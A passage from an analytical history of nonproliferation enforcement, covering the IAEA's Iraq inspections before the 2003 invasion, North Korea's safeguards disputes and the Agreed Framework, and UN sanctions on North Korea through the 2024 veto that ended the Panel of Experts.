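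The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441*, adopted under Chapter VII on 8 November 2002, found Iraq still in material breach of the 1991 ceasefire resolution and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". It allowed inspectors to enter any site without delay, including the presidential palaces, to question scientists in private or abroad, and to halt all traffic around a site while they searched it. Iraq had 30 days to declare everything it held. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

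Resolution 1441 required Blix and ElBaradei to immediately report any interference or failure to disarm, and the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The resolution also recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences", a phrase widely understood to include armed force, according to the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply with Disarmament*.

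All fifteen members voted in favour, but they disagreed about what would follow a breach. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". He added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not prevent any state from enforcing UN resolutions itself. The French ambassador said the Council would keep control at each stage, and the Mexican ambassador said any use of force would need its explicit agreement.

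The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war, concluded that the drafters had deliberately left the text ambiguous to secure consensus. They did not settle how serious a breach had to be, who would determine that it had happened, or whether a second resolution was needed to authorise force. Governments therefore voted unanimously on what Iraq had to do without agreeing on who could decide that it had failed.

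### What the IAEA found

The first inspectors arrived on 27 November. By the end of February, UNMOVIC, which was looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a UN press release on the news site Scoop. ElBaradei reported the IAEA's nuclear inspections to the Council in two statements. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, of 27 January 2003, listed 139 inspections at about 106 locations. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq: An Update*, of 7 March, gave a total of 218 at 141 sites, including 21 that inspectors had never visited before.

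The inspectors tested air and water for traces of nuclear work and drove radiation detectors about 2,000 kilometres in three weeks. They had more trouble with interviews, because scientists at first refused to speak without an Iraqi official present or insisted on taping the conversation and keeping the tape. By 7 March the IAEA had conducted only two interviews without an escort or a recording.

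The easiest American claim to check was that Iraq was rebuilding sites from its old nuclear programme. Bush (2002), in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, said satellite photographs showed this. By late January 2003 inspectors had visited every building that satellite imagery showed to be new or altered since 1998, and had found no prohibited nuclear activity in them. ElBaradei added in March that Iraqi industry had decayed at most sites because foreign support had ended and many skilled staff had left.

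#### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The American government thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. In September 2002 the British government's public dossier, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, put the number at 60,000 or more. It acknowledged that there was "no definitive intelligence" linking the tubes to a nuclear programme, but omitted that they would need substantial re-engineering to work in a centrifuge.

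Colin Powell (2003), the US Secretary of State, made the fullest case to the Council on 5 February. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes. He argued mainly that Iraq had set far tighter tolerances for them than the United States required for comparable rockets, and that successive batches had become more refined. He asked why anyone would take such trouble over rockets that would soon blow up.

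IAEA inspectors and a team of centrifuge specialists went through Iraq's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed the staff involved. They found that before 1987 Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances (the permitted variation in size) by measuring a few imported rockets that they wanted to copy. The copies worked badly, the project stalled repeatedly, and each committee that reviewed it changed the specifications. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one.

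Powell was right that Iraq was not allowed to buy the tubes, and ElBaradei had said in January that the attempt breached resolution 687. But that violation was much less serious than enriching uranium for a bomb. The presidential commission that later investigated the intelligence failure reported in its *Case Study* on Iraq that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. American analysts had dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. The commission concluded that their theory was almost impossible to disprove, because they treated contrary evidence as a further sign of Iraqi deception.

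The IAEA was more cautious about magnets, which centrifuges also need. It found that Iraq had used its imported magnets in missile guidance, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones, and that none of the declared types would fit a centrifuge bearing directly. But Iraq had signed a contract for a magnet production line, and ElBaradei thought it probably had the expertise to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. He proposed to keep monitoring the equipment.

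#### The uranium from Niger

The British dossier also claimed that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". On 27 January ElBaradei told the Council that he did not have enough information to judge such reports and asked governments for more. Bush repeated the British claim the next day in his State of the Union address (White House, *Excerpts from the State of the Union regarding Iraq*, 2003).

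Several governments had given the IAEA documents that appeared to record an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The Agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. It concluded that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. Niger and Iraq both denied any deal, and Iraq suggested that the reports might have come from an official's visit to Niger in February 1999.

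In July 2003 the White House press secretary said that the uranium sentence should not have been in Bush's speech (Burchfield, 2003). The British government stood by its claim. *The search for WMD*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, recounts that a 2004 British review found the intelligence about the 1999 visit credible. The British had not seen the forged documents when they made their assessment, and had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any, so the forgery does not disprove their claim. But the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It found one offer of uranium to Baghdad, which Iraq had turned down because of the sanctions.

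### Why the findings did not settle the matter

In January 2003 ElBaradei asked for a few more months to give the Council credible assurance, calling them "a valuable investment in peace". On 7 March he reported finding no "evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

In *Secretary Powell's Remarks at U.N. Security Council Meeting* (2003), Powell replied that the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991 when its secret programme was discovered. This was a fair reason for caution, but it applied equally to the American estimates, since the intelligence agencies had missed the same programme. He also cited a European government's view that the tubes were too precise for rockets.

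Powell argued more broadly that more inspections could not answer the question, because the test was whether Iraq had decided to disarm. If it had, he said, its officials would be volunteering evidence and inspectors would not have to look under every rock. ElBaradei had taken the opposite position in February, telling the Council that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity but says probe*.

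ElBaradei was probably right about nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and can leave traces that inspectors can detect. Powell had a better case on chemical and biological weapons, which are easier to hide in ordinary industry. UNMOVIC had just compiled 167 pages of unresolved questions about Iraq's non-nuclear weapons and missiles, many about stocks that Iraq said it had destroyed but could not account for. Resolution 1441 covered all these weapons, so a favourable nuclear report was not enough to satisfy it.

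### The second resolution and the invasion

On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, under which the Council would decide that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. The draft, part of which CBS News published, noted that Iraq's December declaration contained false statements and omissions. ElBaradei, however, had said that the nuclear part of the declaration matched what the IAEA already knew about Iraq's pre-1991 nuclear programme but did not answer some old questions about weapon design and centrifuges.

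Britain then offered to give Iraq until 17 March. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France would vote against the resolution whatever the circumstances, and Russia also opposed it. The sponsors had not secured nine votes either. They withdrew the draft on 17 March without a vote, and Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. The UN pulled its inspectors out the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

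The American and British governments argued that they already had the Council's authority:

1. In resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait, uphold later resolutions and restore peace in the region.
2. The ceasefire in resolution 687 suspended that authority on condition that Iraq disarmed, but did not end it.
3. In resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a last chance. Iraq did not take it, so the authority to use force revived.

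Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, published this argument on 17 March. Ten days earlier he had advised the prime minister privately that a second resolution would be the safest legal course.

Opponents replied that the Council had authorised a coalition to reverse the invasion of Kuwait, not to overthrow the Iraqi government twelve years later. They argued that because Iraq had accepted a ceasefire on the Council's terms, only the Council could decide that a breach had ended it. They could also point to resolution 1441, which required reports of a further breach to go to the Council "for assessment", and to assurances from Negroponte and his British colleague that the resolution did not automatically authorise force. The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, said in 2004 that the war was illegal.

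Supporters of the war had one good textual point, which was that resolution 1441 obliged the Council only to "consider" a breach and did not state that force would require a new decision. But the UN Charter generally prohibits force unless the Council authorises it or a state is defending itself, and it is hard to treat the members' silence as permission when they deliberately left the question open to get a unanimous vote. The opponents' reading is therefore more persuasive, though no court with the power to bind the two governments ruled on it.

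ElBaradei's findings had no legal effect on the decision to invade. Resolution 1441 set out what he should do if Iraq obstructed his inspectors, but it gave him no power to delay military action by reporting progress. His findings probably made it harder for the sponsors to win votes. The other members could only withhold their approval, because the United States and Britain could have vetoed any resolution ordering them to stop. The veto protects a permanent member that uses force without authorisation, and it can also protect a state that breaks its safeguards agreement.

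The IAEA also lost control of the search for evidence. UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* reports that ElBaradei asked the Council to let his inspectors resume work, arguing that the IAEA was the only organisation with legal powers to verify Iraq's nuclear disarmament. The occupying powers gave the task to the Iraq Survey Group instead. In June 2007 the Council voted 14 to none, with Russia abstaining, to end the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's nuclear verification office in Iraq.

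### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report supported the IAEA on the main question. The group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991, and that its ability to do so had steadily declined. It also judged that Iraq had done no work on weapon design since 1991, and that rocket production was the best explanation for the aluminum tubes. According to the presidential commission, American intelligence had got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

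The group's findings about Saddam's intentions gave supporters of the war a different argument. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its key findings, the group concluded that he wanted to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that by 2000 or 2001 he had done much to undermine the sanctions. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told American senators that Saddam probably intended to restart the programmes but that his team had found no formal written plan, RFE/RL reported. The evidence came largely from interviews in which detained officials, some of them trying to avoid prosecution, described occasional spoken remarks by Saddam.

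If the group was right, Iraq in 2003 was a future danger, not the present one Bush and Powell had described. ElBaradei had proposed to address that danger with permanent monitoring. Monitoring might have worked, but only if the Council kept up the pressure for years, which it had failed to do in the 1990s.

### Whether the threat of force made inspections possible

Powell attributed Iraq's limited cooperation to the large military force on its borders and the willingness to use it. The timing supports him, since Iraq had kept inspectors out for almost four years and agreed to readmit them only after Bush began to press for action. Without the threat, ElBaradei might have had no findings to report. Annan also thanked the Arab governments that had persuaded Iraq to change its position. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Council that Iraq had become more forthcoming in the previous three weeks,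 "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure".

But a threat encourages a government to comply only if it believes that compliance will prevent the attack. In Cincinnati Bush had said that Iraq could still avoid conflict, but his conditions also required it to stop supporting terrorism, persecuting civilians and trading illicitly. He also said that his administration, like Bill Clinton's, regarded regime change as the only certain way to remove the danger. Iraq's leaders therefore had reason to doubt that satisfying the inspectors would prevent an attack.

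The military build-up also made it harder to give the inspectors more time. ElBaradei wanted several more months, while Powell warned the Council against meeting again in November with the pressure removed and Iraq rearming. Keeping an invasion force in place during further inspections would have been expensive, and withdrawing it might have ended Iraq's cooperation. The governments applying the military pressure could decide how long to wait without the IAEA's consent.

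## North Korea from 1993 to 2003: a referral replaced by a bilateral deal

The Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, after the country refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites. The Council passed a resolution that imposed no penalty, and the following year the United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's plutonium programme. After the freeze collapsed in December 2002, the Board reported North Korea again, five weeks before the invasion of Iraq, but the Council could not even agree on a statement.

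### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. The following month it sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. In it, North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990 from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. The work took place in what North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished reprocessing plant. Such plants dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste.

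Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in used fuel depends on how long it has been in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, told the Council that the samples were like "two gloves which don't match". The waste indicated that North Korea had produced undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium indicated that some waste was missing. The samples suggested several operations, not one, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium was a matter of grams or kilograms.

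The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from another government showed two possible waste stores at Yongbyon. IAEA officials had visited one of these buildings in September 1992 and seen only one storey, which contained military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, North Korea had covered an apparent waste store with earth that autumn, removed the road and planted trees.

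### The request for a special inspection

Blix first asked for an informal visit to the two sites, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the Agency was relying on a third party's information. On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection.

A special inspection goes beyond the routine programme or gives inspectors access to information or places outside the normal limits. Under Article 73 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, the Agency may make one if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate. But Article 77 requires the state's agreement to any additional access. If the state refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to comply without delay. The Board can therefore turn a refusal into a clear case of non-compliance,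 but it cannot force the state to admit the inspectors. According to Blix, the Agency had never before used this power for an undeclared site.

On 25 February the Board studied the satellite pictures in closed session and supported the request without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. In its statement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the government objected to the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and said the United States had fabricated the intelligence about the sites. It argued that if it opened one military site, the Americans would demand another. It also predicted that the United States would take a refusal to the Security Council in order to impose "collective sanctions".

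North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT almost three weeks before the Board reported it to the Security Council, and its statement shows that it expected the report. Article X of the NPT allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea's safeguards agreement would end when it left the treaty. Blix replied that the treaty and the agreement remained in force until the notice expired and that inspectors still had a right of access, but North Korea refused to receive them.

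### Resolution 825 and a "unique status"

On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It reported both findings to the Council. Blix told the Council that safeguards needed its backing to remain credible where a state resisted the Agency's rights.

On 11 May the Council adopted resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement and to reconsider its withdrawal, but set no deadline and imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour, none voted against, and China and Pakistan abstained (UN Security Council, 1993). China preferred talks to pressure and had voted against the report in Vienna, but it let the resolution pass by abstaining in New York.

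WISE International reported that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, during talks with the United States and one day before the notice would have expired. North Korea then claimed a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, which a Western diplomat quoted by The Independent called "a la carte membership of the NPT". The country would let inspectors service the seals and cameras at declared sites, which it called "continuity of safeguards", but would discuss full safeguards only with the Americans. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (1994), it argued that Washington had accepted this status by agreeing to the narrower inspections.

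In practice, inspections depended on North Korea's talks with the United States, although the Agency insisted that North Korea was still a party with full obligations and that inspections could not be tied to talks with a third country. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) recounts that North Korea admitted no inspectors for months after September 1993, then agreed to an inspection after further talks with the United States. In March 1994 it blocked part of that inspection at the reprocessing plant. It later allowed some of the work as a "special exception", citing developments in the American talks.

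The Board informed the Council of the March obstruction. The United States proposed a binding resolution that threatened further action within a month, while China wanted a non-binding statement by the Council's president, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At UN, China Stalls US Drive for Action Against North Korea*. The Council issued a statement on 31 March.

### The crisis of 1994

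The next dispute was over North Korea's claim that the Yongbyon reactor still held its first load of fuel. If that was false, North Korea could have removed an earlier load in 1989 and extracted plutonium from it. Inspectors could test the claim by selecting particular rods as they came out, recording them separately and measuring them later. The IAEA had explained this procedure to North Korea in February 1993.

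On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the Agency that it had begun unloading the fuel. It refused to pause. On 30 May the Council issued another statement, urging North Korea to unload the reactor in a way that kept the measurements possible. The Agency offered three ways of doing so, and North Korea accepted none of them. In early June Blix reported that the opportunity for the measurements had been irreversibly lost. Inspectors could still watch the discharged rods but could no longer use them to reconstruct the reactor's history.

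On 10 June the Board used one of the few penalties available to it and suspended all technical assistance to North Korea except medical aid. The assistance was worth about $250,000. Three days later North Korea withdrew from the IAEA, although its safeguards agreement remained in force.

The United States then proposed sanctions in two phases, according to The Independent's *Washington urges N Korea embargo*. The first would impose an arms embargo, reduce the size of North Korea's diplomatic missions, ban scientific and cultural exchanges and end UN development programmes. The second would freeze North Korean assets and stop North Koreans abroad from sending money home, but only if North Korea expelled the inspectors and the Agency could no longer tell whether the country was diverting plutonium. The Americans left economic sanctions out of the first phase, hoping to avoid a Chinese veto.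 They expected China to abstain, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US to Propose Phased Sanctions On North Korea*.

North Korea had repeatedly said it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war, and the Pentagon took the threat seriously. William Perry, the defence secretary, had drawn up a plan to destroy the Yongbyon site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017) reports that he thought the strike would succeed without spreading radiation. He decided against it because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea. His South Korean counterpart had told him in April that another war would be a hundred times worse than the last, according to American records published by the National Security Archive (2014).

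On 16 June President Bill Clinton decided to send substantial reinforcements to South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. Former President Jimmy Carter was in Pyongyang as a private citizen, meeting North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. PBS recounts that Clinton's senior officials were gathered in the White House when Carter telephoned and told Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, that Kim would let the inspectors stay.

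Gallucci (1994) was cautious in that afternoon's *Press Briefing by Assistant Secretary of State for Political and Military Affairs*, noting that the Council had already asked for inspectors to remain at the reactor. He said the United States would resume talks if North Korea also agreed not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the rods while the talks continued. He described sanctions as a means of getting North Korea to negotiate. North Korea confirmed the terms within a week, and the United States stopped pursuing its resolution.

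Critics accused Clinton of backing down. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* complained that he had reversed his policy in less than a day. Because the Council never voted, nobody knows whether China would have abstained. Even if it had, the first phase of sanctions would have put little economic pressure on North Korea, and Kim's promise to let the inspectors stay removed the trigger for the second.

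### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, fuel plant and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle them all. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. In the meantime, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. South Korea was to provide most of the money for the reactors, about $3 billion. The United States and North Korea also promised to move towards normal political and economic relations.

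North Korea agreed to remain in the NPT, but it did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. It then had to comply before the key nuclear components arrived. The United States thus accepted a delay in obligations that the Board had declared urgent in February 1993.

The Council took up the deal on 4 November at a meeting that lasted five minutes. In a statement recorded in the UN Security Council's *3451st Meeting* (1994), it welcomed the deal, recalled that the safeguards agreement was still binding and asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze. It described the freeze as a "voluntary measure" that went beyond North Korea's treaty obligations. The IAEA now had the Council's support for monitoring a deal it had not negotiated, while the special inspection it had requested remained on hold.

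| Matter | What the IAEA could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The five frozen facilities | Keep inspectors at Yongbyon and check that the facilities stayed shut | Monitor the liquid waste at the reprocessing plant |
| About 8,000 used fuel rods | Keep them under seal and camera surveillance | Measure how much plutonium they contained |
| Operating records | See some of them by 2001 | Put them under seal to protect the evidence |
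| The 1992 declaration | Prepare plans for checking it | Verify that it was correct and complete |

The IAEA reported in 1997 that North Korea called the Agency's demands for monitoring at the reprocessing plant "excessive". North Korea also wanted the preservation of evidence to depend on progress with the Agreed Framework, according to the UN Security Council (1996). The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People’s Republic* (2001) estimated that checking the original declaration would take three to four years, even with full cooperation. Construction of the replacement reactors had begun only in February 2000. The Agency wanted to start checking immediately so that it would finish in time, but North Korea did not let it.

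### Whether the deal was worth making

The best argument for the Agreed Framework is that it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. The fuel rods that North Korea unloaded in 1994, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs by the Arms Control Association's estimate, stayed in storage. The small reactor made no more plutonium, and the two larger ones remained unfinished. The NPT required none of this, because it allows a state to produce and separate plutonium under safeguards. The other options in June 1994 were modest sanctions or military action that risked a war in Korea.

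Opponents argued that North Korea had broken its obligations and received reactors and oil for promising to meet some of them later, and that other governments might conclude that defying inspectors could get them a better offer. The George W. Bush administration took this view when the deal collapsed. In January 2003 its delegate told the Board that North Korea must not turn its violation into "political or economic benefits", according to the U.S. State Department (2003).

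North Korea's reward was smaller than it looked, since nobody ever finished the reactors. The delay to inspections was a more serious problem. The IAEA reported in 2005 that North Korea had never let it verify the 1992 declaration, so the question that began the dispute remained unanswered. But in 1994 the Agency had no prospect of getting into the two sites without a deal. North Korea had refused access, the Council had not compelled it to comply, and the best evidence in the reactor fuel was already gone. The freeze also left a large gap, because it covered only facilities for making plutonium, and the inspectors monitoring it could not search the rest of the country for a uranium enrichment programme.

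### The collapse of the freeze

In October 2002 the United States said that a North Korean official had acknowledged a uranium enrichment programme. The IAEA asked North Korea to explain and got no direct answer. In November the United States and its partners decided to suspend fuel oil deliveries to North Korea. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its nuclear facilities, and over four days from 21 December its staff cut the IAEA's seals and disabled the cameras. The last two inspectors left on 31 December.

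The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records the legal argument that accompanied these steps. North Korea said that it had agreed the freeze with the United States, so lifting it did not concern the Agency. The argument had some force because the Council had called the freeze voluntary, but the Council had also said that the safeguards agreement remained binding. That agreement entitled inspectors to monitor the facilities whether they were frozen or running. ElBaradei offered to move from monitoring the freeze to monitoring under the safeguards agreement, but North Korea did not take up the offer.

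On 6 January 2003 the Board gave North Korea another chance to cooperate. Four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. According to the Acronym Institute, North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993, so the withdrawal took effect on 11 January. If North Korea had to give fresh notice, it remained a party until 10 April. The treaty does not provide for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later, and the dispute left North Korea's status unclear.

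Withdrawing from the NPT frees a state from inspections, but less completely from enforcement. If the withdrawal is valid, the state's safeguards agreement lapses and the Agency loses its right to inspect, even though the state keeps the material and skills it acquired as a member. Withdrawal does not erase earlier violations or limit the Security Council, whose powers do not depend on the NPT. A withdrawing state must also give the Council three months' notice, which allows it time to respond. North Korea's case shows that this time is of little use if the permanent members do not agree on what to do.

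The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council for the second time on 12 February 2003. No member voted against, and Russia and Cuba abstained, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003) quoted ElBaradei as saying that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had left the Agency no choice. This time China voted in favour. But the Board added a line supporting a peaceful, diplomatic solution, and China did not go on to back action by the Security Council.

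The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before North Korea's withdrawal would take effect on the longer count. The United States wanted a statement condemning North Korea. China and Russia opposed it because they feared it would escalate the crisis, RFE/RL reported. On 8 April, China had said that a statement would "complicate" diplomacy, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. The Council's president told reporters only that members had "expressed their concern".

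American troops entered central Baghdad the same day. A commentary by North Korea's ruling party had already cited "the miserable fate of Iraq" as a reason for leaving the treaty. The comparison was self-serving, since North Korea had been evading inspectors for a decade, but it made a promise of security in return for disarmament less persuasive.

The Council took no action on the second report for more than three years. In July 2006, after North Korea tested several missiles, China's ambassador said he had instructions to veto a draft resolution with mandatory sanctions under Chapter VII, according to The New York Sun's *Red China-Russia Plan For North Korea Drops Military Threat*. China accepted such sanctions only after North Korea exploded its first nuclear device that October.

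## North Korea from 2006 to 2026: sanctions and the end of the Panel of Experts

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 the Council had passed ten sanctions resolutions, all unanimously. The Panel of Experts investigated violations of the sanctions, including Russia's, until Russia used its veto to close the panel in 2024.

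### How the sanctions grew

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Embargo on heavy weapons; asset freezes and travel bans; ban on luxury goods; a sanctions committee |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second test | Ban on all North Korean arms exports and most arms imports; the Panel of Experts |
| 2087 (January 2013) | Satellite launch | Clearer powers to seize and destroy prohibited goods |
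| 2094 (March 2013) | Third test | Financial restrictions |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and mineral exports; closure of North Korean bank branches abroad |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports; bans on exporting copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues |
| 2356 (June 2017) | Missile launches | More names on the sanctions list |
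| 2371 (August 2017) | First intercontinental missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth test | Bans on textile exports, joint ventures and new work permits for North Koreans |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil imports capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude at 4 million; all North Korean workers abroad to go home |

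Until 2013 the sanctions were aimed mainly at the weapons programmes and the people who ran them. From 2016 the Council tried to cut off North Korea's export earnings. Resolution 2270 banned coal exports but exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", which importers could interpret generously. Resolution 2321 capped these sales, and resolution 2371 removed the exemption.

China and Russia had their own reasons to oppose the tests. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states that border North Korea, and with each new test North Korea defied demands they had voted for. In 2017 the United States was also threatening military action, and sanctions were the less dangerous response.

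They could also negotiate the terms. Resolution 1718 was limited to measures short of force. Resolution 2397 exempted a port and railway project that Russia used to export its own coal (UN Security Council, 2017). Reuters (2017) reported that a last-minute change gave governments 24 months instead of 12 to send North Korean workers home. The cap on crude oil was close to the amount analysts thought China was already supplying. Because China was by far North Korea's largest trading partner, Chinese customs officers largely determined how much the sanctions hurt.

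### How the Panel of Experts worked

The IAEA could contribute little to this effort. Its inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009, and the Agency has since relied mainly on satellite images. The Panel's task was to find out who was trading with North Korea in breach of the sanctions. It reported to the 1718 Committee, the sanctions committee made up of all fifteen Council members.

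From 2013, the Panel had eight members appointed by the UN Secretary-General, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. By custom, the Security Council's five permanent members, along with Japan and South Korea, each supplied one expert, and the eighth came from another region. The experts could not enter a country without permission or compel anyone to testify. They wrote to governments and companies for explanations, compared satellite pictures with ship-tracking data, and examined goods that states had seized.

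The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In the last, published in March 2024, it estimated that more than 100,000 North Koreans were still working in about 40 countries, over four years after the deadline for their return. *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on the website 38 North, reports that the Panel also found that North Korean tankers had made 87 deliveries by the end of September 2023, probably carrying two or three times the annual limit on refined oil. The analysis adds that the Panel linked 58 suspected cyberattacks over six years to the theft of about $3 billion in cryptocurrency.

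Governments could interfere with these reports before they were published. The experts had to agree unanimously on what to publish. 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) argues that this rule let the Russian and Chinese experts block investigations and weaken conclusions. The Committee also decides by consensus, so any member could delay a finished report.

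In August 2018 Russia stopped the release of a UN report because the report found that North Korea had exceeded its oil cap, according to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report*. The Panel then altered a section of the report on violations by Russians and others. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused the experts of "caving to Russian pressure", according to Lederer's *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report* (2018). The United States then blocked the altered version, Euronews (2018) reported, while Russia complained that the Panel's work was becoming politicised.

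Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat, coordinated the Panel from May 2021 until April 2023, when a dispute among Council members over his role forced him out, according to NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*. He later said that two colleagues were misusing the consensus rule and that the Panel's next report was "inevitably and fundamentally diluted" (Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*). But the rule also meant that when Russian and Chinese experts signed a finding, their governments could not easily dismiss it as American propaganda.

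### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

The Council has added no sanctions since resolution 2397 in 2017. In that resolution it decided to restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile, but doing so required another vote. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022, and the United States proposed cutting both oil caps by a quarter. On 26 May thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first time any permanent member had vetoed sanctions on North Korea. They argued that more sanctions would hurt civilians without bringing North Korea back to talks, and that the United States should offer to ease existing ones.

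By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and it soon needed ammunition. North Korea began supplying it in September 2023.

The sanctions have no expiry date, but the Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), members postponed the 2024 vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, but apparently didn't agree on any changes. Thirteen members then voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

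Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Panel had lost its objectivity and was recycling biased Western information. He also argued that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation in Korea and that the Council should review them every year. Russia had wanted the renewal to include an expiry date for the sanctions, which China supported.

The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom replied that Russia was trying to "silence independent, objective investigations" into violations by North Korea and Russia (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). The Panel's final report, dated three weeks before the vote, had described arms shipments between Russia and North Korea and named Russian ships. USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* traces Russia's irritation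 to spring 2023, when the Panel published a photograph of rail traffic that it linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company.

Russia's complaint that the sanctions had no end date was reasonable, since the United States, Britain or France can veto any resolution to lift them. But an expiry date would have let either Russia or China end the sanctions alone by vetoing their renewal. The timing suggests that Russia's main concern was the investigation of its arms trade with North Korea. The sanctions remained in force after the Panel closed, but its experts could no longer document Russia's violations.

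The Panel kept working for another month, until it closed on 30 April 2024. That April, three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January, and reportedly identified it as North Korean.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

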